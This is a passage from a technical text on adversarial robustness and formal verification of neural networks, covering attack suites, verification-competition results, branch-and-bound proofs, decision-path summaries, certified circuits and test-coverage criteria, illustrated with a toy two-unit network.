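Later researchers built standard suites of attacks so that results would depend less on how hard a defence's inventors had tried to break it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, into a suite called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one classified fewer images correctly under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A classifier that withstands AutoAttack has passed a much harder test than one that withstands a single gradient method. But its accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on its robustness, because another attack might fool it on more images.

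Treating a failed search as proof that no witness exists can produce many wrong answers, as the verification competition shows. SobolBox, a black-box entrant, samples points across the box and then explores around the highest and lowest outputs. If all the outputs it finds stay within the allowed range, it reports that no witness exists. Its author describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, the organisers' stricter scoring credited SobolBox with 795 such reports. The winning tool returned witnesses for 647 of the same 1,080 problems, and four other tools returned nearly as many. At least 362 of SobolBox's 795 reports, or 46%, therefore conflict with a witness that the winning tool found.

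Random sampling is a partial exception, because finding no failure supports a claim about how often failures occur. If n independent draws contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 3/n of the inputs from which the tester drew. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. In their survey, Huang and colleagues call this a statistical guarantee, as opposed to one that rests on a mathematical proof. The statistical guarantee applies only to the distribution the tester sampled, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

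### How a verifier proves that no witness exists

For the toy network, a budget of 0.1 allowed a proof in a few lines. A budget of 0.2 is harder. It lets x1 range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0 to 0.4. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step of the calculation:

1. x1 − x2 is between 0 and 0.8, so h1 is too.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 is between −0.6 and 0.2, so h2 is between 0 and 0.2.
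3. The score, h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1, is therefore at least 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3.

A lower limit of −0.3 on the score is inconclusive, because the label is certain to be A only if the score always stays above zero. The limit is too low because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, and no single input can produce both, since the first needs x1 = 0.4 and the second needs x1 = 0.8.

A better method tracks how each value depends on the inputs. In this box, h1 equals x1 − x2 because x1 − x2 is never negative. The second unit has a kink where it switches on, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. For sums z between −0.6 and 0.2, the line 0.25·z + 0.15 works. Substituting it into the score gives a lower limit of 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.3, which is smallest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals −0.1. This is closer to the score's true minimum but still inconclusive.

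The verifier now splits the problem into two cases. If h2 is off, the score is x1 − x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If h2 is on, the score is 2.1 − x1 − 3·x2, which is smallest at (0.8, 0.4), where it is also 0.1. Every allowed input falls into one of the two cases, so the label is A throughout the box.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower limit, and if the limit is inconclusive, it splits the problem and computes a limit for each part. It discards the parts it has proved safe and keeps splitting the rest. It can split on whether a unit is on or off, as here, or halve an input's range. It stops when no parts remain, when it finds an actual witness, or when time runs out.

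With a budget of 0.25, the case in which h2 is on has a minimum of −0.1 at (0.85, 0.45), so the verifier returns that point as a witness. The proof at 0.2 and the witness at 0.25 show that the smallest budget that allows a flip is between these two values. We can calculate it exactly here because, once both units are on, raising both inputs by e gives a score of 0.9 − 4·e, which reaches zero at e = 0.225. A verifier can approach this number by testing budgets in between. Huang and colleagues use the term "anytime approximate guarantee" for limits that a tool can keep improving from both sides in this way.

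### Why proofs become expensive

The toy problem needed one split because only one unit could be either on or off within the box. With n such undecided units, there may be up to 2^n cases. Twenty units allow about a million, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu aircraft network would allow about 2 × 10^90 if all were undecided. In practice, a small budget fixes many units as on or off in advance, and good limits rule out whole groups of cases at once. A larger budget leaves more units undecided and makes groups of cases harder to rule out.

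How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is written as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a program that generates test problems for verifiers, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its units are undecided, while its output for every input stays the same.

There is probably no method that is always fast. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, a 2017 result that Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in a large class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

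Another of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "p or q or not r" into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) can encode this clause. If each variable is 0 or 1, the unit equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Other units reject inputs between 0 and 1. A witness is then a solution to the puzzle, and a proof that no witness exists shows that the puzzle has no solution. The problem is hard in general, but not in every case. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, some with as many as 100 variables.

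### What current verifiers can prove

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, has been held every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Each problem pairs a network with a specification, and a tool solves it by returning a valid witness or correctly reporting that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The winner in both 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with the straight-line limits described above and runs on graphics processors. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), returning 1,182 witnesses and 1,982 proofs that none exists.

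The 94% is flattering, because almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP and its 4,000-parameter networks. The winner's results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved | Proofs | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, ACAS Xu (2026) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classification, safeNLP (2025) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 433 | 647 |
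| Malware classification (2025) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 | 131 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (2026) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision Transformers (2025) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 125 | 0 |
| VGG16 photographs (2025) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 17 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 specifications change only a single pixel, which probably leaves few units undecided. The Transformers are smaller than any in the concolic study, and their designers made them easier to analyse by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component with a simpler one. The best tool still failed on more than a third of their cases. The attention calculation contains exponentials and products, so a verifier has to approximate smooth curves as well as kinks. The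 α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, also deliberately made the sample hard by removing most images for which an attack found a witness or a basic verifier found a proof.

The results of a deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple show how much harder it is to find proofs than witnesses. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and, if that fails, computes straight-line limits without splitting. In 2026 it found 1,007 witnesses, about 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's total.

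Running out of time also affects comparisons between classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was designed to make them easy to verify. It had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. A budget of two pixel levels gave these results for a standard and a wider version of the same CIFAR-10 network:

| Network | Correct label | Correct and proved robust | Out of time |
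|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The experiment does not show which network is more robust. The verifier proved robustness for fewer images on the wider network, but any of the unfinished cases might be robust too. The true share of images that are both correctly labelled and robust is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one.

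### Wrong verdicts

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Invalid witnesses do little harm, because running the network on them exposes the error. In 2026 a newcomer, Agate, had 955 answers marked wrong, and its author traced part of the poor result to a late bug that corrupted its witnesses. A false proof is much more dangerous, because there is no single input to run that would expose the error.

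The competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a witness for the same problem. If none does, the false proof earns the same ten points as a correct one. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the Transformer benchmark may not expose such errors, because its designers removed most of the images with known witnesses. The winner's 125 proofs on that benchmark have therefore had little independent testing.

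The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems whose witnesses are hidden where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. In the 2025 version, all 50 problems had a witness, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, claimed 12 proofs, and CORA claimed 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 witnesses, though its own team had designed the test. On CIFAR-100 in the same year, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN returned witnesses for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claimed proofs conflict with a witness. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

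In 2026 the organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers wrong and 94 of NeuralSAT's. These counts include missing or invalid witnesses, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Five tools had no wrong answers. One of them was the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. An auditor can reduce the risk of relying on a false proof by running two verifiers that share little code. It would be better if each verifier wrote out its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

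### Proofs about exact numbers

Many verifiers model networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round. The toy network's score at (0.75, 0.45) is exactly 2.1 − 0.75 − 1.35 = 0, so the label should be B. When a computer evaluates the network's original formulas from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic, rounding errors give a score of about +8 × 10^−17, and the label is A. The same calculation in 32-bit arithmetic gives a score of about −8 × 10^−8, and the label is B.

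In the 2025 competition, some witnesses broke the specification on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine. The organisers therefore scored the main track twice, once requiring an exact violation on their own machine and once accepting violations to within a millionth. They marked 62 answers wrong under the first rule and 495 under the second. SobolBox accounted for most of the increase, going from 55 wrong answers to 437.

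Accepting near misses can also make two correct answers contradict each other. If the organisers loosen a specification slightly, a witness may exist for the loosened version but not for the original, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly returned a witness. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input and fixed the software that re-runs each witness. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the witness still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that these rules make the results reproducible but do not settle which borderline witnesses are real.

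Some verifiers allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does so on an ordinary processor, according to its developers, but they don't claim the same for the graphics processors it uses for large networks. Even when a verifier allows for rounding, the deployed system may use a different number format or add numbers in a different order. An auditor can therefore ask how far the proved score stays from the boundary. The toy proof for a budget of 0.2 keeps the score at 0.1 or more, which is about a million times larger than the 32-bit error above. A proof with a margin of one billionth would give little assurance about the deployed classifier.

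### How much a proof covers

A proof is also limited to its specification. If the classifier mislabels an image, a proof that the label is robust shows that it gives the same wrong label throughout the region, which is usually small. Geng and colleagues studied a two-dimensional slice of the ACAS Xu inputs in which one irregular area corresponds to the advice "weak left". They drew the largest boxes they could verify around three reference points, stopping where witnesses appeared. Together the boxes covered 4.23% of the area. Regions defined by activation patterns can follow the irregular shape better, and the best of these covered 32.43%.

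That slice has only two dimensions, but a photograph has thousands, and almost every new photograph will fall outside the small boxes around the images an auditor has tested. An operator could run the verifier on each new input, but this would be slow. The competition allowed 100 seconds per image for the small Transformers, and the best tool still produced no answer on 75 of the 200 images.

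## How is a decision summarised as a path through the network?

In a ReLU network, the inputs that share an activation pattern form a region, and one linear formula gives the score throughout it. The toy network has two hidden units and therefore four patterns. The lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1 divide the square of possible inputs into four triangles, one for each pattern:

| h1 | h2 | Score | Label |
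|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 − x2 + 0.1 | always A |
| off | off | 0.1 | always A |
| on | on | 2.1 − x1 − 3·x2 | A or B |
| off | on | 2.1 − 2·x1 − 2·x2 | A or B |

Each row is an exact path. It gives the state of every unit between input and output, and the resulting formula. Together, the four rows describe the network completely.

The starting input (0.6, 0.2) has the pattern (on, off) and a score of 0.5. The witness (0.85, 0.45) has the pattern (on, on) and a score of −0.1. Between the two points, h1 stays at 0.4 and h2 rises from 0 to 0.3. Since h2 has a weight of −2, its rise accounts for the whole 0.6 drop in the score. This witness therefore has only one explanation, unlike the witness at (0.6, 0.6), which had two competing ones. Holding h2 at zero restores the label A, while holding h1 at its old value changes nothing because h1 is the same at both points.

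### Too many paths to list

*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) explains how to produce such a table automatically. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and follows both outcomes of every comparison, whereas a concolic tester starts from the outcomes of an actual run. The result is a decision tree in which each branching point checks whether one unit's sum is above zero and each leaf holds a linear function. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input. The paper's worked example has two inputs and seven hidden units, which would allow 2^7 = 128 patterns, but the tree has only 13 leaves because no input can produce the other patterns.

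The number of regions can grow as a verifier's cases do, up to 2^n for n units. Most networks have far fewer regions than this limit, but Schlüter and Nolte cite theoretical and practical results that still suggest exponential growth. They say most models of interest have at least 100 units, for which the limit is about 10^30. They therefore also define partial trees, which follow only some branches or stop partway through the layers. Where a branch stops early, the tree describes the first layers exactly and treats the rest of the network as a black box. Concolic testers explore partial trees of this kind.

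Even one exact path through an image classifier is hard to read, because it lists the states of thousands of units and ends in a formula with a coefficient for every pixel value. A readable summary has to leave some units out, and the methods for choosing which units to keep give very different guarantees.

### Patterns that leave some units open

Geng and colleagues describe a class by giving each unit one of three states, based on the class's training examples. A unit is "on" if at least a share δ of the examples, such as 99%, switch it on, "off" if at least that share leave it off, and "either" otherwise. A verifier then checks whether every input that matches this pattern receives the right label. If necessary, the check covers only inputs within a box around a known example.

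If the proof succeeds, the algorithm changes one unit at a time to "either" and keeps each change if the proof still succeeds. It stops when no remaining unit can be changed without the proof failing, though trying the units in a different order might have led to a different pattern. For the "weak left" area of the aircraft network, this step added the last six percentage points of the 32.43% coverage.

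In the toy network, the pattern "h1 on, h2 off" guarantees the label A. If we open h1, the pattern becomes "h2 off" and the score is h1 + 0.1, which is always positive, so the guarantee survives. If we open h2 instead, the pattern becomes "h1 on", which includes the witness at (0.85, 0.45), so the proof fails. The guarantee therefore depends only on h2 being off.

The proof step is not feasible for large networks. When Geng and colleagues applied their approach to the image classifier VGG-19, they used adversarial examples to estimate which units matter but could not verify the resulting patterns.

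*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns on-off rules from data. The tool records which units in one layer are on for each training image, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's behaviour from those states. Each branch that makes no mistakes on the training images becomes a rule. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 2 specifies the on-off states of 15 of the 32 units in a layer. All 917 training images that match it are twos that the network labels correctly. The rule did have exceptions on separate test images, where it was right for 94.7% of matches and covered only 18.4% of the correctly labelled twos.

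The tool can also send a rule to a verifier. It first tries to prove the rule for a box around all the training images that support it. If that fails, it narrows the claim to the layer values of a single image, and finally to that image alone, where the proof is certain to succeed. An auditor who receives a "proved" rule therefore needs to know which region the proof covers.

### Critical decision paths

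A different approach scores the units and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *NPC* (Neuron Path Coverage; Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the critical decision path, which is built this way. The paper's main aim was to score how thoroughly a test set exercises a network.

Xie and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted label's score among the units of the previous layer, then the layer before that, and so on back to the input. Each unit's part of the score is its relevance, and the relevance values in each layer add up to the score. Units that count against the label have negative relevance. In each layer, Xie and colleagues select the units with the highest positive relevance, from the highest down, until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the label's score.

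To summarise many inputs, the method groups the paths of all training examples that receive the same label into a few clusters. Within each cluster, it keeps every unit that is critical for more than a fraction β of its examples. Clustering matters because one label can have several different paths. On the digit classifier, paths from different clusters of the same label were about as dissimilar as paths from different labels. One cluster of fours, for example, contained fours that look like nines.

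The first version of the concolic study, by Hong and colleagues, adapts this method. It uses SHAP values as the measure of relevance, and α becomes a share of the units instead of a share of the relevance. For a set of inputs S, the definitions are:

- R(n, x) is the SHAP value of unit n for the label that the network gives to x.
- In each layer, the critical units for x are those with the highest R(n, x), up to a share α of the layer. A unit with R(n, x) ≤ 0 never counts.
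- path(x) is the set of critical units from all layers.
- w(n) is the share of inputs x in S for which path(x) contains n.
- summary(S) is the set of units with w(n) > β.

The two versions of α are not comparable. When Xie and colleagues set α to 80% on their digit classifier, they kept an average of only 12.8% of the units per layer, because a few units carried most of the relevance. Both definitions select units separately in each layer, so the chosen units need not form a connected path.

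For the toy network's hidden layer, let α be 50%, so the layer keeps at most one of its two units, and let the background be (0, 0), where both units are off. The network is linear after this layer, so a unit's SHAP value for label A is its weight times the change in its value from the background. For label B, the sign is reversed. At (0.6, 0.2), h1 contributes +0.4 to A and h2 contributes nothing, so the path is {h1}. At the witness (0.85, 0.45), h2 contributes +0.6 to B and h1 contributes −0.4, so the path is {h2}.

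The path for the witness agrees with the exact analysis, but the path for the starting input is misleading. It contains h1, although the label would still be A if h1 were zero. The unit that guarantees the label, h2, gets no credit because it is off both at this input and at the background.

### The 245 units that 39 witnesses share

Hong and colleagues applied these definitions to a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits that has 678 parameters. Their tester had found 39 witnesses for it, each with at most eight changed pixels. The witnesses covered many combinations of original and new labels, and no pair dominated. Using α = 20%, they counted the units that were critical for many witnesses. Of 4,430 units, 245 passed with β = 50% and 1,355 passed with β = 30%. The abstract presents this as "recurring, compact decision logic shared across attacks".

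To judge that claim, we need to know how much overlap to expect without any shared attack logic. Suppose each witness's critical units were a random 20% of all units, independent of the other witnesses. With β = 50%, a unit passes if it is critical for at least 20 of the 39 witnesses. Each unit would have about a 1 in 75,000 chance of passing, so we would expect 0.06 units to pass. In fact 245 did, so random selection can't explain the overlap.

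But no one would expect random selection, even for ordinary images. Handwritten digits sit in the middle of the frame, and the margins are black in nearly every picture. A unit that responds only to the margin has the same value in the image and in the background, so its SHAP value is zero and it can never be critical. Suppose this rules out half of the units in each layer. The path then has to draw its 20% from the other half, so each of those units has a 40% chance of selection. The effect on the expected numbers is large:

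| β | Units reported | Expected if all units are equally likely | Expected if half can never be critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 245 | 0.06 | about 230 |
| 30% | 1,355 | about 330 | about 2,000 |

The assumption in the last column is too crude to explain the results, since it predicts too many units at β = 30%. But it shows that black margins alone could produce roughly the overlap reported at β = 50%.

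Measurements by Xie and colleagues also suggest that ordinary images share many critical units. They calculated the overlap between two paths as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. On their digit classifier, the overlap averaged 63% for two images of the same digit and 39% for images of different digits. It would be about 7% for two random sets of units of the same size as the paths. They used a different network and relevance method, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but units that matter for almost every input are clearly common.

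Hong and colleagues needed to compare their summary of the witnesses with a summary of ordinary images, computed with the same α, β and background, but the paper does not report this comparison. The 39 original images would be the best choice, because each differs from its witness by only a few pixels. If most of the 245 units also appeared in the summary of the originals, they would be units that the classifier uses for digits in general. Only units that appeared for the witnesses and not for the originals would be evidence of a logic specific to attacks.

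Without it, the result can be misleading, as the toy network shows. Every witness with the label B has the path {h2}, so h2 passes for any β below 100%. But every ordinary input with that label, such as (0.3, 0.9), also has this path, because the label B requires a lower score and h2 is the only unit that can lower it.

The total of 4,430 units probably includes the 784 input pixels and counts the activation, pooling and flattening steps as separate layers. The four layers that the paper lists have only 1,614 outputs between them, but including these extras gives exactly 4,430. Flattening only rearranges values, and the activation function passes positive values through unchanged, so a single important unit could account for several of the 245.

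The witnesses also do not have most of their paths in common. With α = 20%, one path can contain up to 886 units, so the 245 shared units would be little more than a quarter of a full path. The paper suggests using the shared units to guide later searches and as targets for repair. Both uses depend on whether the units are related to the attacks. The later version of the study, in which Hong and colleagues tested larger classifiers, drops the path analysis and uses SHAP only to guide the search.

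### Switching units off

If a path really carries a decision, switching off its units should change the label, and switching off all the other units should not. Xie and colleagues ran both tests by setting units to zero, and used the results to choose α for each classifier. These are the results at the chosen settings:

| Classifier | Share of units in the path | Labels changed with the path off | Labels changed with all other units off |
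|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 layers | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 12 layers | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG16 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG16 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The last column is stronger evidence than the near-perfect results with the path off. On the digit classifier, switching off about 87% of the units left 98% of the labels unchanged. The path-off results are harder to interpret because zeroing a fifth of every layer is severe damage and might change most labels whichever units were chosen. Switching off an equally large random selection of units would show how much of the effect is specific to the path.

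Switching off part of a path can have a very different effect from switching off all of it. In the 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, switching off the whole path changed all of the labels, but switching off its most relevant fifth changed only 9%. Other units in the path apparently compensate for the missing ones, so a developer who tests one unit or a small group may wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. In VGG16, trained on the same photographs, however, switching off the top fifth changed 98% of the labels.

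A summary of many inputs is also less complete than a path for one input. When Xie and colleagues built one path per digit and raised β from 60% to 90%, the path shrank from 16.9% to 10.4% of the units. The share of labels that changed when all other units were switched off rose from 2.3% to 59.8%. The units shared by nearly all images of a digit were not enough to recognise it. The 245 units in the concolic study make up 5.5% of that network's units, and Hong and colleagues do not report switching them off.

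All these tests replace a unit's output with zero. If the unit never outputs zero on real inputs, this puts the rest of the network in an unfamiliar state. Some researchers instead use the unit's average value or its value on another input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that these alternatives still test only a limited number of values.

Their own method uses a verifier to check circuits, which are parts of a network that are supposed to produce its behaviour on their own. The verifier receives two copies of the network with the same input. One copy is complete, and in the other everything outside the circuit has a fixed value. The verifier then tries to prove that the two copies' outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in a region around the chosen images. To find a small circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network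 and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes the check.

Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual approach, which runs the same check only on sample inputs. They built 100 circuits for each of four image datasets. The components were single units for the digit images and convolutional filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across the image) for the others.

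| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

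On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although each had passed its tests on the sample inputs. The certified circuits hold by construction and are only slightly larger, but the sampled ones took less than a second to find. The same kind of failure can happen in the toy network. Around (0.6, 0.2), a circuit with only h1, with h2 fixed at zero, matches the full network exactly as long as each input changes by at most 0.1. If each input can change by 0.25, h2 can reach 0.3 and the circuit's score can be wrong by 0.6.

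The researchers also tested the circuits by letting the values outside them vary across all those possible for inputs in the region. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed, depending on the dataset, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with average values.

A certificate guarantees that a circuit reproduces the network's output, but other circuits may reproduce it too. In an example from the same paper, a small logic network combines six components and always outputs its second input, x2. One component computes x2 directly. Another computes x1, and a third computes whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true; combining these two results also gives x2. Both circuits are correct for every input, but they share no components.

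### Backgrounds, paraphrases and interpretable stand-ins

SHAP-based paths depend on the background, just as SHAP values do. With (0, 0) as the background, the toy network's path for the input (0.6, 0.2) is {h1}. If we use (0.5, 0.9) instead, h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.4 at the background. Relative to that background, h1 contributes +0.4 to label A and h2 contributes +0.8 because it switches off at the input, so the path becomes {h2}.

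Re-running every witness guards the concolic search against misleading scores, but a path summary has no such safeguard. An auditor can recompute the summary with several random background sets and discard units that don't appear every time. This removes sampling noise, but the remaining units may still depend on the image collection if every set is drawn from it.

Researchers who study language models often avoid analysing individual units, because a single unit may respond to many unrelated things. Instead, they train a second, more interpretable network to stand in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a layer's activity from a short list of active features, and a transcoder imitates a layer's calculation. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The explanation describes the original model only to the extent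 that the stand-in matches it.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these features stay the same when the wording changes. In five small open language models, with up to about two billion parameters, they compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. In the least stable layer, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. For two lists of 20, that is roughly 8 to 16 shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, or about 2 to 11 features.

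In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen describe microbes, but after a synonym replacement they describe workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by reading the features would block the first version and might allow the second.

The stand-ins may not cause all of this instability. GPT-2, one of the five models, changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements, so some features should have changed too. Stable features would not prove that a stand-in is accurate, either. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case in which a stand-in reports the same harmless features for every input.

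They therefore use a verifier to measure the stand-in's accuracy directly. For one layer and a set of possible activity values, it proves an upper limit δ on how much the layer and its stand-in can differ in any coordinate. Attacks that search for large differences give a lower limit on the largest difference. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing error is not just due to the verifier's weakness. In the first layers, the proved limit for the autoencoder was below 1, but paraphrases changed the model's own activity by similar amounts.

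Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for one of GPT-2's middle layers with a penalty on its worst-case error over a set of inputs. This lowered the proved limit on this error by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. However, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 most active features would remain in the top 20.

These certificates cover one layer at a time. The researchers built each layer's set of activity values from sampled paraphrases, because verifiers cannot yet follow all possible paraphrases through the whole model. To join the proofs for successive layers, each layer's set must contain everything the previous layer can produce, but the set for the retrained autoencoder was about five times too small. Even an accurate stand-in can have too few features to represent everything the model computes, so a dangerous concept could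 be missing from the list.

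## Does exercising more of the network make a test set better?

Xie and colleagues designed critical decision paths as a coverage criterion, a measure of how thoroughly a test set exercises a classifier. With a good criterion, an auditor could check whether a developer's tests missed part of the network, and the developer could generate more tests until they covered all of it.

### From flight software to neural networks

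The idea of exercising more of the network comes from ordinary software testing, where a test can't expose a faulty line unless it runs that line. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails for only one input value, which random tests would almost never include. They compare it to an image classifier that mistakes a clown for a car, an error that ordinary tests would miss because very few pictures contain a red nose.

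Engineers who write the most critical flight software follow a stricter rule than running every line. As Sun, Huang and colleagues explain in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the avionics standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed. It applies to decisions that depend on several true-or-false conditions, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve when "(a or b) and c" is true. Four tests are enough:

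| Test | a | b | c | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | no |
| 2 | true | false | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | true | no |
| 4 | false | true | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 already make every condition both true and false, and they produce both outcomes. But all three conditions differ between them, so they don't show which one changed the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a, tests 3 and 4 only in b, and tests 1 and 4 only in c.

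Since one input usually runs all of a neural network's code, researchers count what the units do instead.

### What the criteria count

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. At threshold 0, a ReLU unit is covered if any test makes its output positive.

In the toy network, the starting input (0.6, 0.2) switches on h1 and the witness (0.6, 0.6) switches on h2, so together they cover 100% of the hidden units at threshold 0. But (0.8, 0.3) reaches 100% by itself because it switches on both units, and the network correctly labels it A. Raising the threshold to 0.5 doesn't help, because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.8) together reach 100% and neither breaks the owner's rule that the label must be A whenever x1 is larger than x2.

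Low coverage is more informative. If no test switches on h2, the test set provides no evidence about the weight −2, because every test returns A and would still return A if someone changed that weight to +2.

Later criteria make finer distinctions. Several of them start by recording the lowest and highest value that each unit takes on the training data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, define the main ones:

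- k-multisection coverage divides each unit's training range into k equal sections, and is the share of all sections that the tests reach. A single test reaches at most one section per unit, so full coverage takes at least k tests.
- Boundary coverage counts the regions below and above each unit's training range, and is the share of them that the tests reach. A stricter version, strong activation coverage, counts only the upper regions.
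- Top-k coverage is the share of units that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

Sun and colleagues adapted the avionics rule to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. Under their sign-sign criterion, two tests cover a pair if the first unit switches on or off from one test to the other, no other unit in its layer does, and the second unit switches too. If we treat the toy network's score as the second unit, (0.6, 0.2) and (0.85, 0.45) cover the pair of h2 and the score, because h2 switches on, h1 stays on, and the score changes sign, from 0.5 to −0.1. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

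Sun and colleagues proved that any test set with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage. An even stricter criterion requires a test for every possible activation pattern, which is impractical for real networks but easy for the toy network. Even a test set that meets this criterion can miss the error. The inputs (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) cover all four activation patterns, and none of them breaks the owner's rule. The input (0.85, 0.45) does break it, although it has the same pattern as (0.8, 0.3).

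Xie and colleagues' path coverage compares each test's critical path with the summary paths for the label the classifier gave the test. In each layer, the overlap is a number between 0 and 1, which falls into one of 200 equal bins. Coverage is the share of all these bins that the tests reach. A second version uses the activation values along the path instead of the overlap.

### The evidence for coverage

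DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, because at least one of them must then be wrong. It follows a gradient that increases both the disagreement and the output of a unit that no test has yet activated. The researchers ran it on 15 networks with 132,057 units in total, including image classifiers, malware detectors and steering systems for cars, and it found thousands of disagreements. On average, its inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random test inputs, which is expected because the tool is designed to raise coverage.

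The researchers also ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits with the coverage goal switched off and on, which is a better test of what the goal adds:

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Average change to the image, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

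The coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and a tester can produce any number of failures with the same cause by making tiny changes to one failing image. The argument is reasonable, but they measured diversity as the distance between each generated image and its own starting image, which doesn't show whether the generated images differ from one another. In this experiment, the tool could only brighten or darken the whole image, so "more diverse" meant a larger change in brightness.

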